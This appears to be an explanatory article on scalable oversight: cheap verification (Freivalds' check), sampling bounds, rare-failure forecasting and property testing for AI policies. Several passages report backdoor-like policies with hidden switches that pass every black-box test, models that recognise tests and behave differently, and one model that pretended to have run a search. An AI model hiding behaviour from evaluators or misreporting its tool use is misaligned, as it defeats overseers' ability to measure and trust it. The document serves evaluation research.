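# When checking an AI system's behavior costs less than simulating it

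## What is being checked, and what counts as cheap

Verifying a computation means establishing that its result is correct. The simplest way is to repeat the work and compare results, but since the 1970s computer scientists have looked for methods that take less work. AI safety researchers took up the subject because AI systems produce long and difficult work faster than people can check it. They use the term "scalable oversight" for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too hard for the supervisor to check directly. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a language model that drafts legal contracts. Before the developer can give the model feedback on a draft, someone has to judge every passage, and paying a lawyer to read an entire long contract for one training signal is unreasonably expensive.

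How far a supervisor can reduce the resources needed for checking depends on what they want to know and which resource they are trying to save.

### One output, or a whole policy

An AI system computes a function from inputs to outputs, which researchers call a policy. The policy may be random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Simulation means running the policy, or repeating its whole computation, to learn what it outputs. Someone who distrusts the system may want to know whether it computed a particular output correctly, or whether the policy behaves acceptably on all inputs.

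An answer to one of these questions does not settle the other. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, imagine a student, Bob, who gives a language model an algebra problem and gets back the number 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that average does not guarantee that this answer is right. Conversely, a proof that the model computed one answer properly does not show what it will do with the next prompt. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, observe that work on verifiable machine learning has mostly proved that the computations inside an evaluation were done correctly, and that such proofs are very hard to turn into statistical guarantees about the model. Whoever chooses the test data and metrics can steer the result even if every calculation is correct.

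"Computed correctly" is ambiguous. *Sable* (2026), which presents a proof system for language models running on someone else's servers, uses it in a narrow sense. An output is correct if y = F(W, x, r), meaning that the procedure F produces the text y from the model's weights W (the numbers it learned in training), the prompt x and a random seed r. A client who receives only the text cannot tell whether the provider ran the advertised model, ran a more coarsely compressed copy, or cut the answer short. Amit and colleagues want a stronger guarantee, that 42 is the solution to Bob's problem. A provider can run a model faithfully and still return a wrong answer, so a proof in the narrow sense protects Bob against the provider but not against the model's own mistakes.

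### Three costs and two baselines

A check can use computation, runs of the model, and human judgments. These differ widely in price, and using less of one may not reduce the use of the others. Chen and colleagues therefore count the checker's running time separately from the number of questions sent to a human expert or a database. Couteau and colleagues separate the cost of collecting test inputs from the cost of evaluating the model on them, and they point out that evaluation costs less when a program does it than when experts label outputs by hand.

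"Cheap" is also relative to a baseline, which for a single output is the work of repeating the computation. In *Delegating Computation*, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) consider a weak device that hands a job to a stronger, untrusted machine. They require that checking the result take significantly less time than doing the job, because otherwise there would be no point in handing it over. Amit and colleagues build the same requirement into their definitions, because a checker with as much computing power as an honest machine could do the machine's work itself.

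For language models, even this baseline is less reliable than it sounds, because an honest server and an honest re-run may produce different outputs. Computers round decimal numbers as they calculate, and *Sable* notes that the results therefore depend on the low-level code that does the arithmetic, the number of requests the server handles together, and the order in which it adds numbers. If these differences change one word of the output, everything after it can change too.

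The baseline for checking a whole policy is to run it on every input, which is impossible in practice. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) has about 10^470 possible prompts of exactly 100 tokens. If the policy is random, each prompt needs more than one run. Someone also has to decide whether each output is acceptable. Any practical check therefore leaves most inputs untested and has to rely on an assumption about how the tested inputs relate to the rest.

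### Freivalds' check

The standard example of a check that takes less computation than repeating the work is a test of whether two matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, were multiplied correctly. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published it in 1977, and the course notes for the University of Washington's *Randomized Algorithms and Probabilistic Analysis* list it among the first published uses of randomness in algorithms.

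Suppose a server claims to have multiplied two n × n matrices A and B and returns a matrix C. The product has n² entries, and by the schoolbook method each takes n multiplications, which makes n³ in all. For n = 1,000 that is 10^9. Freivalds' check goes as follows:

1. Draw a random vector r, a column of n zeros and ones.
2. Compute Br, and then A(Br).
3. Compute Cr.
4. Accept C if the two results agree, and reject it otherwise.

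The client never multiplies A by B. Raskhodnikova (2022), in *Randomness in Computing*, counts three matrix-vector products in one check, each taking about n² multiplications, for a total of about 3 million when n is 1,000.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The true product has rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), but the server returns C with rows (4, 4) and (10, 9). With r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (4, 8) and Cr is (4, 9), so the client rejects C. With r = (1, 0), both are (4, 10), so the client accepts the wrong product. Two of the four possible vectors, (0, 1) and (1, 1), expose the error.

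The odds are never worse than that. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a nonzero entry somewhere, say d in row i and column j. The check misses the error only if every entry of Dr is zero, including the i-th. Now hold every entry of r fixed except the j-th. Switching that one from 0 to 1 changes the i-th entry of Dr by exactly d, so at most one of the two settings can make it zero. A wrong product therefore escapes one check with probability at most 1/2. Twenty checks with fresh random vectors leave a chance of at most 1 in 2^20, about one in a million. They cost 6 × 10^7 multiplications, roughly a seventeenth of the schoolbook price, and the advantage grows with n. At n = 100,000 the same twenty checks cost less than a sixteen-hundredth of it. (Multiplication methods faster than the schoolbook one narrow the gap.)

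The check is efficient mainly because matrix multiplication is linear. Since A(Br) equals (AB)r, the client can test a random combination of all the entries at once, and a single wrong entry makes the test fail for at least half of the possible choices of r. A more obvious check is to recompute a few entries of C at random. Each entry takes 1,000 multiplications, and if only one of the million entries is wrong, the client must recompute half of them, using 5 × 10^8 multiplications, to have an even chance of finding it. Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2024), in *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory*, put the running time of such spot-checking at about n³ when there is one error, which is no better than doing the multiplication.

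The client has to draw r at random after the server has committed to an answer, because a server that knew r in advance could choose a wrong C for which Dr is zero. Bennett and colleagues describe finding a fast check without randomness as a longstanding challenge. Their deterministic method is faster than multiplication only if C is guaranteed to be wrong in comparatively few places.

The saving also depends on the multiplication taking many more steps than reading the matrices. The matrices hold about n² numbers and the schoolbook method takes n³ steps, so a check can read every number and still take fewer steps than the multiplication. This is often not true for language models. When a model writes one token at a time, much of its work is multiplying a matrix by a single vector, which takes about as many steps as reading the matrix. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Maverick*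 that Freivalds' check then takes as much work as the multiplication itself. Because the weights stay the same from one request to the next, they can process each weight matrix once, in advance, with an error-correcting code, which spreads any single wrong number over many positions. The client then needs to look at only a few random positions for each product. A laptop and a desktop computer using their system generated text from the model Qwen3-32B between 81 and 270 times faster than they could by running the model themselves, partly because the model did not fit in either machine's memory.

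### Provers, oracles and kinds of access

In Freivalds' setting, the server is the prover, a capable but untrusted party that tries to convince someone of a claim. The client is the verifier, which checks the claim and has less computation, or fewer human judgments, available than the system it checks. In AI oversight, the prover is often the AI system itself.

A good verifier is complete, meaning that it accepts true claims with high probability, and sound, meaning that it rejects false claims with high probability whatever the prover does. Freivalds' check has perfect completeness, since a correct product always passes, and each repetition improves its soundness. Amit and colleagues require soundness even against a prover that knows exactly how the verifier works and has unlimited computing power. A safety test that works only on models that don't try to defeat it is not sound in this sense,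 however well it has done so far.

A query is one request for the value of a function at a chosen input, such as one run of a model or one question to a human expert. A verifier with black-box access to a model can only make queries and see the outputs. With white-box access, it can also read the weights or the code. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add a grey-box level between the two, which gives a limited view of the model's internals. They report that companies often gave outside evaluators only black-box access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) likewise found that most third-party assessments at the start of 2026 relied on public information and publicly accessible products. Freivalds' check requires more than black-box access, because the client must hold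 A and B and know exactly what the server was supposed to do with them.

Human judgment can't be inspected this way. Theorists model it as an oracle, a source of answers that anyone can query but nobody can look inside, and Chen and colleagues treat a database such as the web the same way. The difference from matrices is serious because Freivalds' check relies on an algebraic law of multiplication that relates each entry of the product to entries the client can combine with little computation. Nobody has written down a law that relates a lawyer's opinion of one clause to the same lawyer's opinion of the next.

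### A running example

In an invented example, a model gives 1,000,000 answers, each something like a long contract. Each answer depends on 10,000 small expert judgments, such as whether one clause contradicts another or whether a definition covers the case it should. If each judgment costs $10, checking one answer in full costs $100,000. Checking all of them takes 10 billion judgments and costs $100 billion. At five minutes per judgment, this is more than 400,000 working years of expert time.

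Cheaper computing hardly reduces this cost. A perfect proof that the server ran the right model on the right prompt would leave all 10 billion judgments to make. The overseer can reduce that number in two ways. One is to examine fewer answers and draw a conclusion about the policy from part of its behavior. The other is to make fewer judgments within each answer, accepting a single output without checking everything that supports it. These savings multiply if both are available, but they depend on different assumptions.

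Six conditions can make checking a system take less work than simulating it. The overseer may be able to tolerate a small share of failures. The property being checked may have local structure, so that a few well-chosen queries expose a violation. The weights may be readable enough to predict behavior without running the model. The computation may be fully written down, as it is for matrices, with no oracle inside it. A second model may act as a truthful opponent and point out the first one's errors. Or the answer may be robust, staying the same when a few of the judgments it rests on are wrong. According to *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), researchers had so far relied on the last two conditions to get around a proof that no general method reduces the number of oracle queries a verifier needs.

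## Random sampling, and why rare failures make it expensive

An overseer who can tolerate a small share of failures can run the policy on randomly chosen inputs, judge the outputs, and infer how it behaves on the rest. Pollsters and factory inspectors use the same method. In the running example, checking 300 of the 1,000,000 answers costs $30 million instead of $100 billion. How much the overseer can conclude from those 300 answers depends on how rare a failure they are worried about.

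### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a policy fails on a share ε of the inputs it meets. One random run comes out clean with probability 1 − ε, and m independent runs all come out clean with probability (1 − ε)^m. Since 1 − ε is never larger than e^(−ε), this is at most e^(−mε). The overseer wants a policy this bad to pass with probability no higher than some small δ. Solving e^(−mε) ≤ δ for m gives

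m ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε.

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is nearly 3, so about 3/ε clean runs are enough. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs at 95% confidence | Price at $100,000 per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 | $30 million |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | $300 million |
| one in a million | about 3 million | $300 billion |

The last row costs more than checking all million answers because the formula applies to independent random draws, which can pick the same answer more than once. An overseer who never repeats an answer needs fewer checks. If exactly one of the million answers is bad, a sample of n different answers misses it with probability 1 − n/1,000,000. Finding it with 95% confidence therefore takes 950,000 checks and costs $95 billion, only 5% less than checking every answer.

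The 95% means that a policy that failed at rate ε or more would pass such a test at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular policy is good, which also depends on what the overseer had reason to believe beforehand. Going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the number of runs by only about half, because δ enters through a logarithm. Each tenfold reduction in ε, however, takes ten times as many runs.

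The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of possible inputs. However many prompts a language model can receive, 3,000 randomly sampled runs without a failure rule out a failure rate above 0.1% with about 95% confidence, just as a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a city. Sampling can therefore take much less computation than simulating the whole policy.

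The formula assumes that the overseer recognizes every failure. If the overseer catches only half of them, the test needs twice as many runs. If the overseer always misses a certain kind of failure, no number of runs will rule it out. The formula also assumes that the test finds no failures. An audit plan that allows for one failure needs about 4,700 runs, instead of 3,000, to rule out a failure rate above 0.1%.

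### Measuring a failure rate costs more than ruling one out

Sometimes the overseer needs the failure rate itself, for example to tell whether a new model is worse than the old one. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average strays from the true average, guarantees that ln(2/δ)/(2g²) runs give an estimate within g of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, that is about 18,400 runs for an accuracy of one percentage point and 1.84 million for a tenth of a point. The random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so ten times the accuracy requires a hundred times as many runs.

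Hoeffding's bound holds for every possible failure rate, so it overstates the error when failures are rare. If the true rate is p, the number of runs needed is then closer to p/g², which can still be large. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that measuring a failure rate of 10^-5 with a standard error of 10^-6 takes about 10 million runs. Ruling out a rate above 10^-5 would take 300,000 runs without a failure.

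### Why no black-box method does better in the worst case

If the overseer works alone and has only black-box access, choosing inputs more cleverly does not, in general, reduce the number of runs needed far below 1/ε.

Suppose an overseer is testing either a policy that always behaves well or one that behaves identically except on a hidden set of inputs, where it fails. The hidden set is a randomly chosen share ε of all inputs. Any input the overseer tries lies in this set with probability ε, so m tries find the set with probability at most mε. If every try misses, the overseer sees exactly what the good policy would have produced. An overseer who always passes the good policy and wants to catch a bad one 95% of the time therefore needs mε to be at least 0.95. For a failure rate of one in a million, that means at least 950,000 runs. Random sampling needs about 3 million, so no strategy can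 improve on it by more than a factor of about three.

Choosing each input based on earlier answers works no better than fixing the whole list of inputs before starting. Until a run hits the hidden set, every answer is one the good policy would also have given, so the overseer learns nothing about where to look next.

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) turns this argument into a lower bound on the error in estimates of risk. Srivastava makes the hidden set unpredictable by defining it with a random hash function, so every new query has the same chance ε of landing in the set, however the overseer chose it. Harm is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and L is the difference in average harm between inputs in the hidden set and all others. Any overseer who makes m queries, adaptive or not, has an expected error of at least εL(1 − mε)/4 on some policy in the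 family.

The error that the bound guarantees is only of order ε. If ε is one in a million, the estimate could be off by less than a millionth, which matters only if failures this rare do serious damage. The bound also describes the worst case, and real failures may cluster in ways that a search can exploit. The theorem assumes that the overseer can't read the weights and gets no help from the model's owner.

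### Repairable errors and catastrophic ones

Whether 1/ε checks are worth paying for depends on how much a failure costs. Suppose that repairing a bad contract costs $2,000. After 300 clean checks, the overseer can be fairly confident that no more than 10,000 of the million contracts are bad, so repairs will cost at most $20 million. Tightening the guarantee to 0.1% would lower that limit to $2 million but cost another $270 million, so it wouldn't be worthwhile. When each error is small and repairable, only the total damage matters, and a modest sample is enough to put a limit on it.

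Suppose a single failure would be a catastrophe, and the overseer wants at most a 1% chance of one across the million answers. The failure rate then has to be below about one in 100 million. Ruling out a higher rate takes 300 million clean runs, which is 300 times the size of the deployment. At $100,000 per answer, those runs would cost $30 trillion. The ratio is the same for a deployment of any size, because a larger one needs a proportionally lower failure rate.

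Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* argued that statistical methods require impractical amounts of testing for software on which lives depend. The arithmetic is the same, with hours in place of runs. At the strictest level of the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, a system in continuous operation must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years on one machine. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that only relatively modest claims of reliability are scientifically justifiable.

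Self-driving cars are a more familiar case. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven, so by the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock estimated that a fleet would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would have taken test fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years. They concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

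One advantage of language models over cars is that a developer can run many copies at once. Three million runs may be affordable if a program can grade them, but not if each run needs 10,000 expert judgments.

### When test inputs differ from the inputs in use

All these figures assume that the overseer draws test inputs from the same distribution as the inputs the policy will meet. Reliability engineers call that distribution the operational profile, and *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to language models. A reliability figure therefore describes a model under a particular profile, and the same model can be reliable for one group of users and not for another. The method also assumes that tasks are independent, so it does not cover an agent whose memory or tools carry the effects of one task into the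 next.

Srivastava's bound for passive evaluation, where the overseer only samples at random from a test distribution, shows how much a mismatch between test and deployment inputs can matter. The policy has a hidden switch that is on for at most a share ε of test inputs but at least a share D of deployment inputs. The policy is indistinguishable from a safe one when the switch is off, but its outputs never overlap with the safe policy's when the switch is on. If the overseer sees no deployment inputs, any estimate of deployment risk has an expected error of at least DL(1 − ε)^m/4 for at least one of the two policies.

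With ε at one in a million, D at 20%, L at 1 and 100,000 test runs, the error is at least 4.5 percentage points. Unlike the adaptive bound, this one grows with D, so when test inputs differ from those in use, a test can find no failures even though the risk is large. If the switch is off for every test input, more runs do not reduce the bound. This can happen without bad intent. Srivastava's example is a car whose test data contain little snow but whose owner lives where it snows all the time.

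Srivastava also proves, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that a policy can pass every feasible black-box test and still misbehave throughout deployment if the deployment inputs contain a signal that the tester cannot produce. Srivastava acknowledges that the proof does not show that ordinary training produces such policies.

OpenAI tested how closely a test distribution can match real use by replaying past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They then compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior in these replies with the rates after release. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.75, but the forecast for one behavior, using the web browser as a calculator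 while acting as if it had run a search, was off by a factor of 21. The method predicted this behavior in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and it occurred in 35.2.

Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved, and not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. So the simulation has to resemble the real environment in everything the model interacts with, not just the prompts. For GPT-5.4, the only model whose forecasts the team fixed before looking at the outcomes, the method did no better on average than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. It did better mainly for behaviors whose rates had changed.

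Replaying real conversations made the tests harder to recognize, which matters because a model that can detect a test may behave differently during it. A detector built on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

Even with a good match, rare failures take many samples to detect. With about 700,000 conversations, the rule of three would rule out rates above roughly 0.0004%. Williams and colleagues claim only to rule out rates above 0.003%, because they assume their audit reliably notices a new kind of misbehavior only after at least ten occurrences, and they allow for ten different new kinds. They also point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it even once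 is about 10%.

### Extrapolating to failures that have not happened yet

If testing at the scale of deployment requires too many tests, the remaining option is to extrapolate. Butler and Finelli had examined reliability growth models, which project future reliability from the record of faults found and fixed, and concluded that these could not remove the need for excessive testing. Language models offer more to extrapolate from, because their outputs are random and a prompt that looks safe may occasionally produce a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

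Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these hidden probabilities to make forecasts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test prompt, they compute the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. They then examine how the largest p rises with the number of prompts n, assuming that −ln p for that worst prompt falls as a power of n.

As an invented example of this assumption, suppose −ln p is 16 for the worst prompt in 100 and 8 for the worst in 1,000. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in n, it will be 4 for the worst in 10,000 and 2 for the worst in 100,000. These values correspond to failure probabilities of about one in 9 million, one in 3,000, 2% and 14%. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts, none of them likely to fail in a single run, could thus predict that a deployment of 100,000 prompts will contain one that fails about one time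 in seven.

Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest values on suitably transformed axes and extend it. They tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that underestimates can miss real failures, while overestimates cause false alarms and misdirect auditing effort.

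The straight line is an assumption about the tail of the distribution, which the test has not reached. Extreme value theory partly supports this assumption. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three families of curves, and the line is right for one of them, the Gumbel. Jones and colleagues chose the line partly by analogy with how a model's training loss falls as computing power grows. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), which extrapolates to large numbers of attacks, assumes a different curve, the Beta distribution, for the success rates.

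Nobody can check such a choice beyond the range of the data. Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test set, while real ones run to billions of queries. They also assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, which would not hold if attackers adapted to the model. A hidden switch of Srivastava's kind would defeat the method too. If the test prompts never turn it on, their probabilities contain no evidence of it, and the extrapolated line misses the failures it causes.

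It is also hard to measure p when it is tiny. Jones and colleagues mostly computed the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is fast but misses every other way of saying the same thing. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sample from that, and correct for the difference. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer with probability 1/10 and the original with probability 1/10,000, each such answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method needs access to the weights, but it takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than running the original. Their results also show that the risk can vary greatly with wording. Rewording one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B from about one in 8 million to 28%.

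Other methods look for failures in stages. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, monitor partly written answers and allocate more samples to those that seem to be heading for a failure. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only black-box access but require a graded measure of severity, such as the length of a runaway answer. They keep the worst prompts, generate variations on them, and repeat, then multiply the shares kept in each round to estimate how rare the failure is. If each round keeps a tenth, six rounds reach one in a million. They obtained estimates from as few as 200 runs, but used artificial prompts, so the results do not show how often the behavior occurs in real use. The method also depends on the failure having milder versions, so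 it does not suit failures that appear all at once.

Kim and colleagues report the largest saving, which comes from the way failures cluster. They tested models on school mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers. In one problem, 82% of the errors of the open model gpt-oss-20b occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. Their algorithm samples more often from values that have already caused failures, then corrects for this shift. This cut the number of runs by a factor of up to 156, though by less than four in another case. The algorithm doesn't adjust its sampling after a round without failures, and Kim and colleagues had to leave out the combinations of model and problem in which failures were too rare to find.

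## Property testing: when a few queries settle a question about the whole function

Random sampling works when each output can be judged on its own. Some questions about a policy depend instead on how its outputs compare, such as whether a lending policy ever treats an applicant worse for having a higher income. Computer scientists have studied such questions since the 1990s in a field called property testing. For some properties, they have found tests in which the number of queries does not depend on the number of possible inputs.

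### What a tester guarantees

A property is a set of functions, and the distance between two functions is the share of inputs on which they differ. A function is ε-far from a property if it differs from every function in the set on at least a share ε of inputs. A tester, as Ron (2009) defines it in *Algorithmic and Analysis Techniques in Property Testing*, is an algorithm that can query an unknown function f and meets two conditions:

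- If f has the property, the tester accepts with probability at least 2/3.
- If f is ε-far from the property, the tester rejects with probability at least 2/3.

The success probability of 2/3 is arbitrary. Repeating the test and taking the majority verdict raises it to 1 − δ and multiplies the number of queries by only about log(1/δ). Some testers have one-sided error, meaning they never reject a function that has the property.

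If f lacks the property but is less than ε away from it, either verdict counts as correct. Roughgarden's *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) explains why testers need this gap. If a function with the property is changed at one input, a tester can reliably find that input only by querying nearly all of them, just as finding a single bad answer among a million requires checking nearly every answer. The gap limits the tester's task to violations that affect many inputs.

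This is enough when errors are cheap to fix, as with the faulty contracts that cost $2,000 each. *Property Testing and Its Connection to Learning and Approximation* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron, 1998) gives the example of approving a design, where a tester accepts every good design and very probably rejects any that would need many changes later.

### The linearity test

The standard example concerns functions that take a string of n bits and return one bit. Such a function is linear if its output is the sum of a fixed subset of the input bits, with 1 + 1 = 0. Equivalently, f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for every pair of inputs, where x + y adds the strings bit by bit. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld published a test for linearity in 1993:

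1. Draw two random inputs, x and y.
2. Query f(x), f(y) and f(x + y).
3. Reject if f(x) + f(y) differs from f(x + y).
4. Otherwise start again with fresh inputs, and accept after a fixed number of rounds without a failure.

For example, let f add the first and third of four bits modulo 2. For x = 1010 it returns 1 + 1 = 0, and for y = 0110 it returns 0 + 1 = 1. The sum x + y is 1100, for which f returns 1 + 0 = 1. This equals f(x) + f(y), so f passes this round, as a linear function always does. If a fault had changed the output for 1100 to 0, f would have failed.

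Ron notes that if f is at distance ε from the nearest linear function, a random triple fails with probability at least ε. At ε = 5%, 60 triples therefore all pass with probability at most 0.95^60, or 4.6%, so 180 queries detect that f is not linear about 95% of the time. This bound doesn't depend on n, the number of input bits, so 180 queries are enough for a 20-bit function with about a million inputs and for a 100-bit function with about 10^30.

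The figure is slightly conservative. Any of the three queries can hit a faulty value, so when faults are rare, the failure rate is closer to 3ε. Ron proves that it is at least 3ε(1 − 2ε), which is 13.5% at ε = 5%. Together, the two bounds show that 21 triples, or 63 queries, are enough for 95% confidence.

The test needs on the order of 1/ε queries, as random sampling does, but unlike sampling, it doesn't require an overseer to know which outputs are right. It compares f with all 2^n linear functions at once by checking f's outputs against each other.

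### Why small checks can settle a large question

The test works because a function that passes most of these small checks must be close to one that passes all of them. Ron constructs that second function from f. If f were linear, f(x + y) + f(y) would equal f(x) for every y, so each y gives an estimate of what f(x) should be. Let g(x) be the value most of these estimates give, and let η be the share of triples that fail.

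First, g is close to f. At any input x where they differ, at least half of the estimates disagree with f(x), and each disagreement is a failed triple, so f and g differ on at most a fraction 2η of inputs.

Second, g is linear if η is below 1/6. Ron shows that for every x, a random estimate equals g(x) with probability at least 1 − 2η. Now take any inputs a and b and a random y. Each of these equations fails with probability at most 2η:

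- g(a) = f(a + y) + f(y)
- g(b) = f(a + b + y) + f(a + y)
- g(a + b) = f(a + b + y) + f(y)

Since 6η is less than 1, some y satisfies all three equations. Adding the first two cancels f(a + y) and leaves the third equation's expression for g(a + b), so g(a) + g(b) = g(a + b).

Linearity suits this argument because it consists entirely of constraints on three values, and every input appears in a great many of them. Faults at many inputs must therefore break many constraints. With other sets of constraints, widespread faults can break only a few. Suppose a list holds the numbers from 500,001 to 1,000,000, followed by the numbers from 1 to 500,000. Half the entries would have to change to put the list in order, yet only one pair of neighbors is out of order. A tester that compared a few random pairs of neighbors would almost certainly accept the list.

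The proof also provides a way to repair outputs, called self-correction. If f differs from a linear function on 5% of inputs, each estimate of the linear function's value at x is wrong at most 10% of the time, and the majority of five independent estimates is wrong less than 1% of the time. This holds for every x, including those where f itself is wrong.

### Functions of few variables, and functions that never decrease

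Other properties take more queries to test, though still far fewer than querying every input. For example, a function is a k-junta if it depends on at most k of its n variables. An auditor might want to know whether a lending model with 1,000 yes-or-no fields uses only ten of them. *Distribution-free Junta Testing* (2018) describes a tester by Eric Blais that needs on the order of k/ε + k log k queries, regardless of n. For k = 10 and ε = 5%, that is about 233 queries, multiplied by a constant.

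Blais's tester divides the variables into random blocks and looks for two inputs that agree on every block already known to matter but produce different outputs. If it finds such a pair, another block must matter. The tester finds that block by changing one input into the other in stages, halving the set of candidate blocks each time. If it finds k + 1 blocks that matter, f depends on more than k variables, and the tester rejects f.

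A lender might care more about monotonicity. Suppose every field is coded so that 1 is the favorable value. The policy is monotone if changing a field from 0 to 1 never turns an approval into a refusal. The simplest tester picks a random applicant and a random field, queries the policy with the field set to 0 and to 1, and rejects the policy if it approves the applicant at 0 but refuses at 1.

Roughgarden proves that each comparison exposes an ε-far policy with probability at least ε/n. The proof repairs the policy one field at a time, swapping the two outputs wherever they are in the wrong order. These swaps never increase the number of violations in any other field, so one pass makes the policy monotone and changes at most two outputs for each original violation. Making an ε-far policy monotone takes at least ε2^n changes, so the policy has at least ε2^(n−1) violations among its n2^(n−1)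 pairs, a share of at least ε/n.

With 100 fields and ε = 5%, each comparison has at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of succeeding, so 95% confidence takes about 6,000 comparisons, or 12,000 queries. That is many more than 180 but a tiny fraction of 2^100. Later testers reduced the dependence on n to about √n by comparing inputs that differ in many fields. *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that no tester can do much better.

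### Testing compared with learning

An overseer could also learn the whole function from examples and then inspect the result. Goldreich and colleagues use this idea to show that testing whether a function belongs to a class never takes many more examples than learning it with a proper learner, meaning one whose guess is always in the class.

The tester runs the learner with accuracy ε/2 and gets a guess h at the function f. It then draws roughly log(1/δ)/ε fresh examples, estimates how often f and h differ, and accepts if the estimate is below 3ε/4. If f belongs to the class, h is probably within ε/2 of it. If f is ε-far from the class, it is ε-far from any h the learner could return.

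If f is linear, a learner can find which bits f adds up by querying the n inputs that contain a single 1. Comparing f with the sum of those bits on 60 random inputs then gives 95% confidence at ε = 5%. This takes 80 queries for 20 bits and 160 for 100 bits, both fewer than the linearity test's 180. For a million bits, learning takes over a million queries, while the linearity test still takes 180.

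The restriction to proper learners matters because a learner may assume that f belongs to the class, while a tester must also be right about functions outside it. Goldreich and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, some classes are hard to test but easy to learn if the learner can guess functions from a wider class. The difficulty is computing time, since any class that can be learned from a modest number of examples can also be tested with a modest number, though the computation may take exponentially long.

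### A driving test for values

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) asked in *Value Alignment Verification* whether a short exam could certify that a robot shares a person's values. They assumed that each state of the world has k known features, such as whether the robot is in water, and that the person's reward for a state is a weighted sum of these features, w·φ(s). The robot has its own weights w′ for the same features and takes only actions that maximize its long-run reward. They call the robot exactly aligned if every policy that is optimal under its weights is also optimal under the person's.

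Their main theorem is that efficient exact verification is then possible if the tester can ask for the robot's weights, its rewards in chosen states, its estimates of long-run value, or its preferences between pairs of trajectories.

To build the exam, the tester works out the best actions in each state under the person's weights. For each pair of a best action and a worse alternative, the tester computes the expected total of each feature the robot would encounter after each action, counting later steps for less, and subtracts the worse action's totals from the best action's. These differences form the rows of a matrix Δ. A robot with weights w′ passes if every entry of Δw′ is positive, which means that its weights also favor the person's choice in every comparison. Brown and colleagues prove that a rational robot that passes is aligned. Many rows follow from others, and removing them leaves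 a short exam that works for any rational robot.

Suppose a person gives each step of a delivery route a weight of −1 and each crossing of a flowerbed −10. The first test question compares a clean six-step route with a four-step route that crosses a flowerbed. The clean route has two more steps and one fewer crossing, so the person prefers it by −2 + 10 = 8. A robot with weights −1 and −1.5 gets −2 + 1.5 = −0.5, so it prefers the flowerbed route and fails. A robot with weights +1 and −10 passes this question even though it favors longer routes, so the test needs a second question that compares clean routes of six and eight steps. A robot with weights −3 and −30 passes both questions, as it should, because it ranks all routes exactly as the person does.

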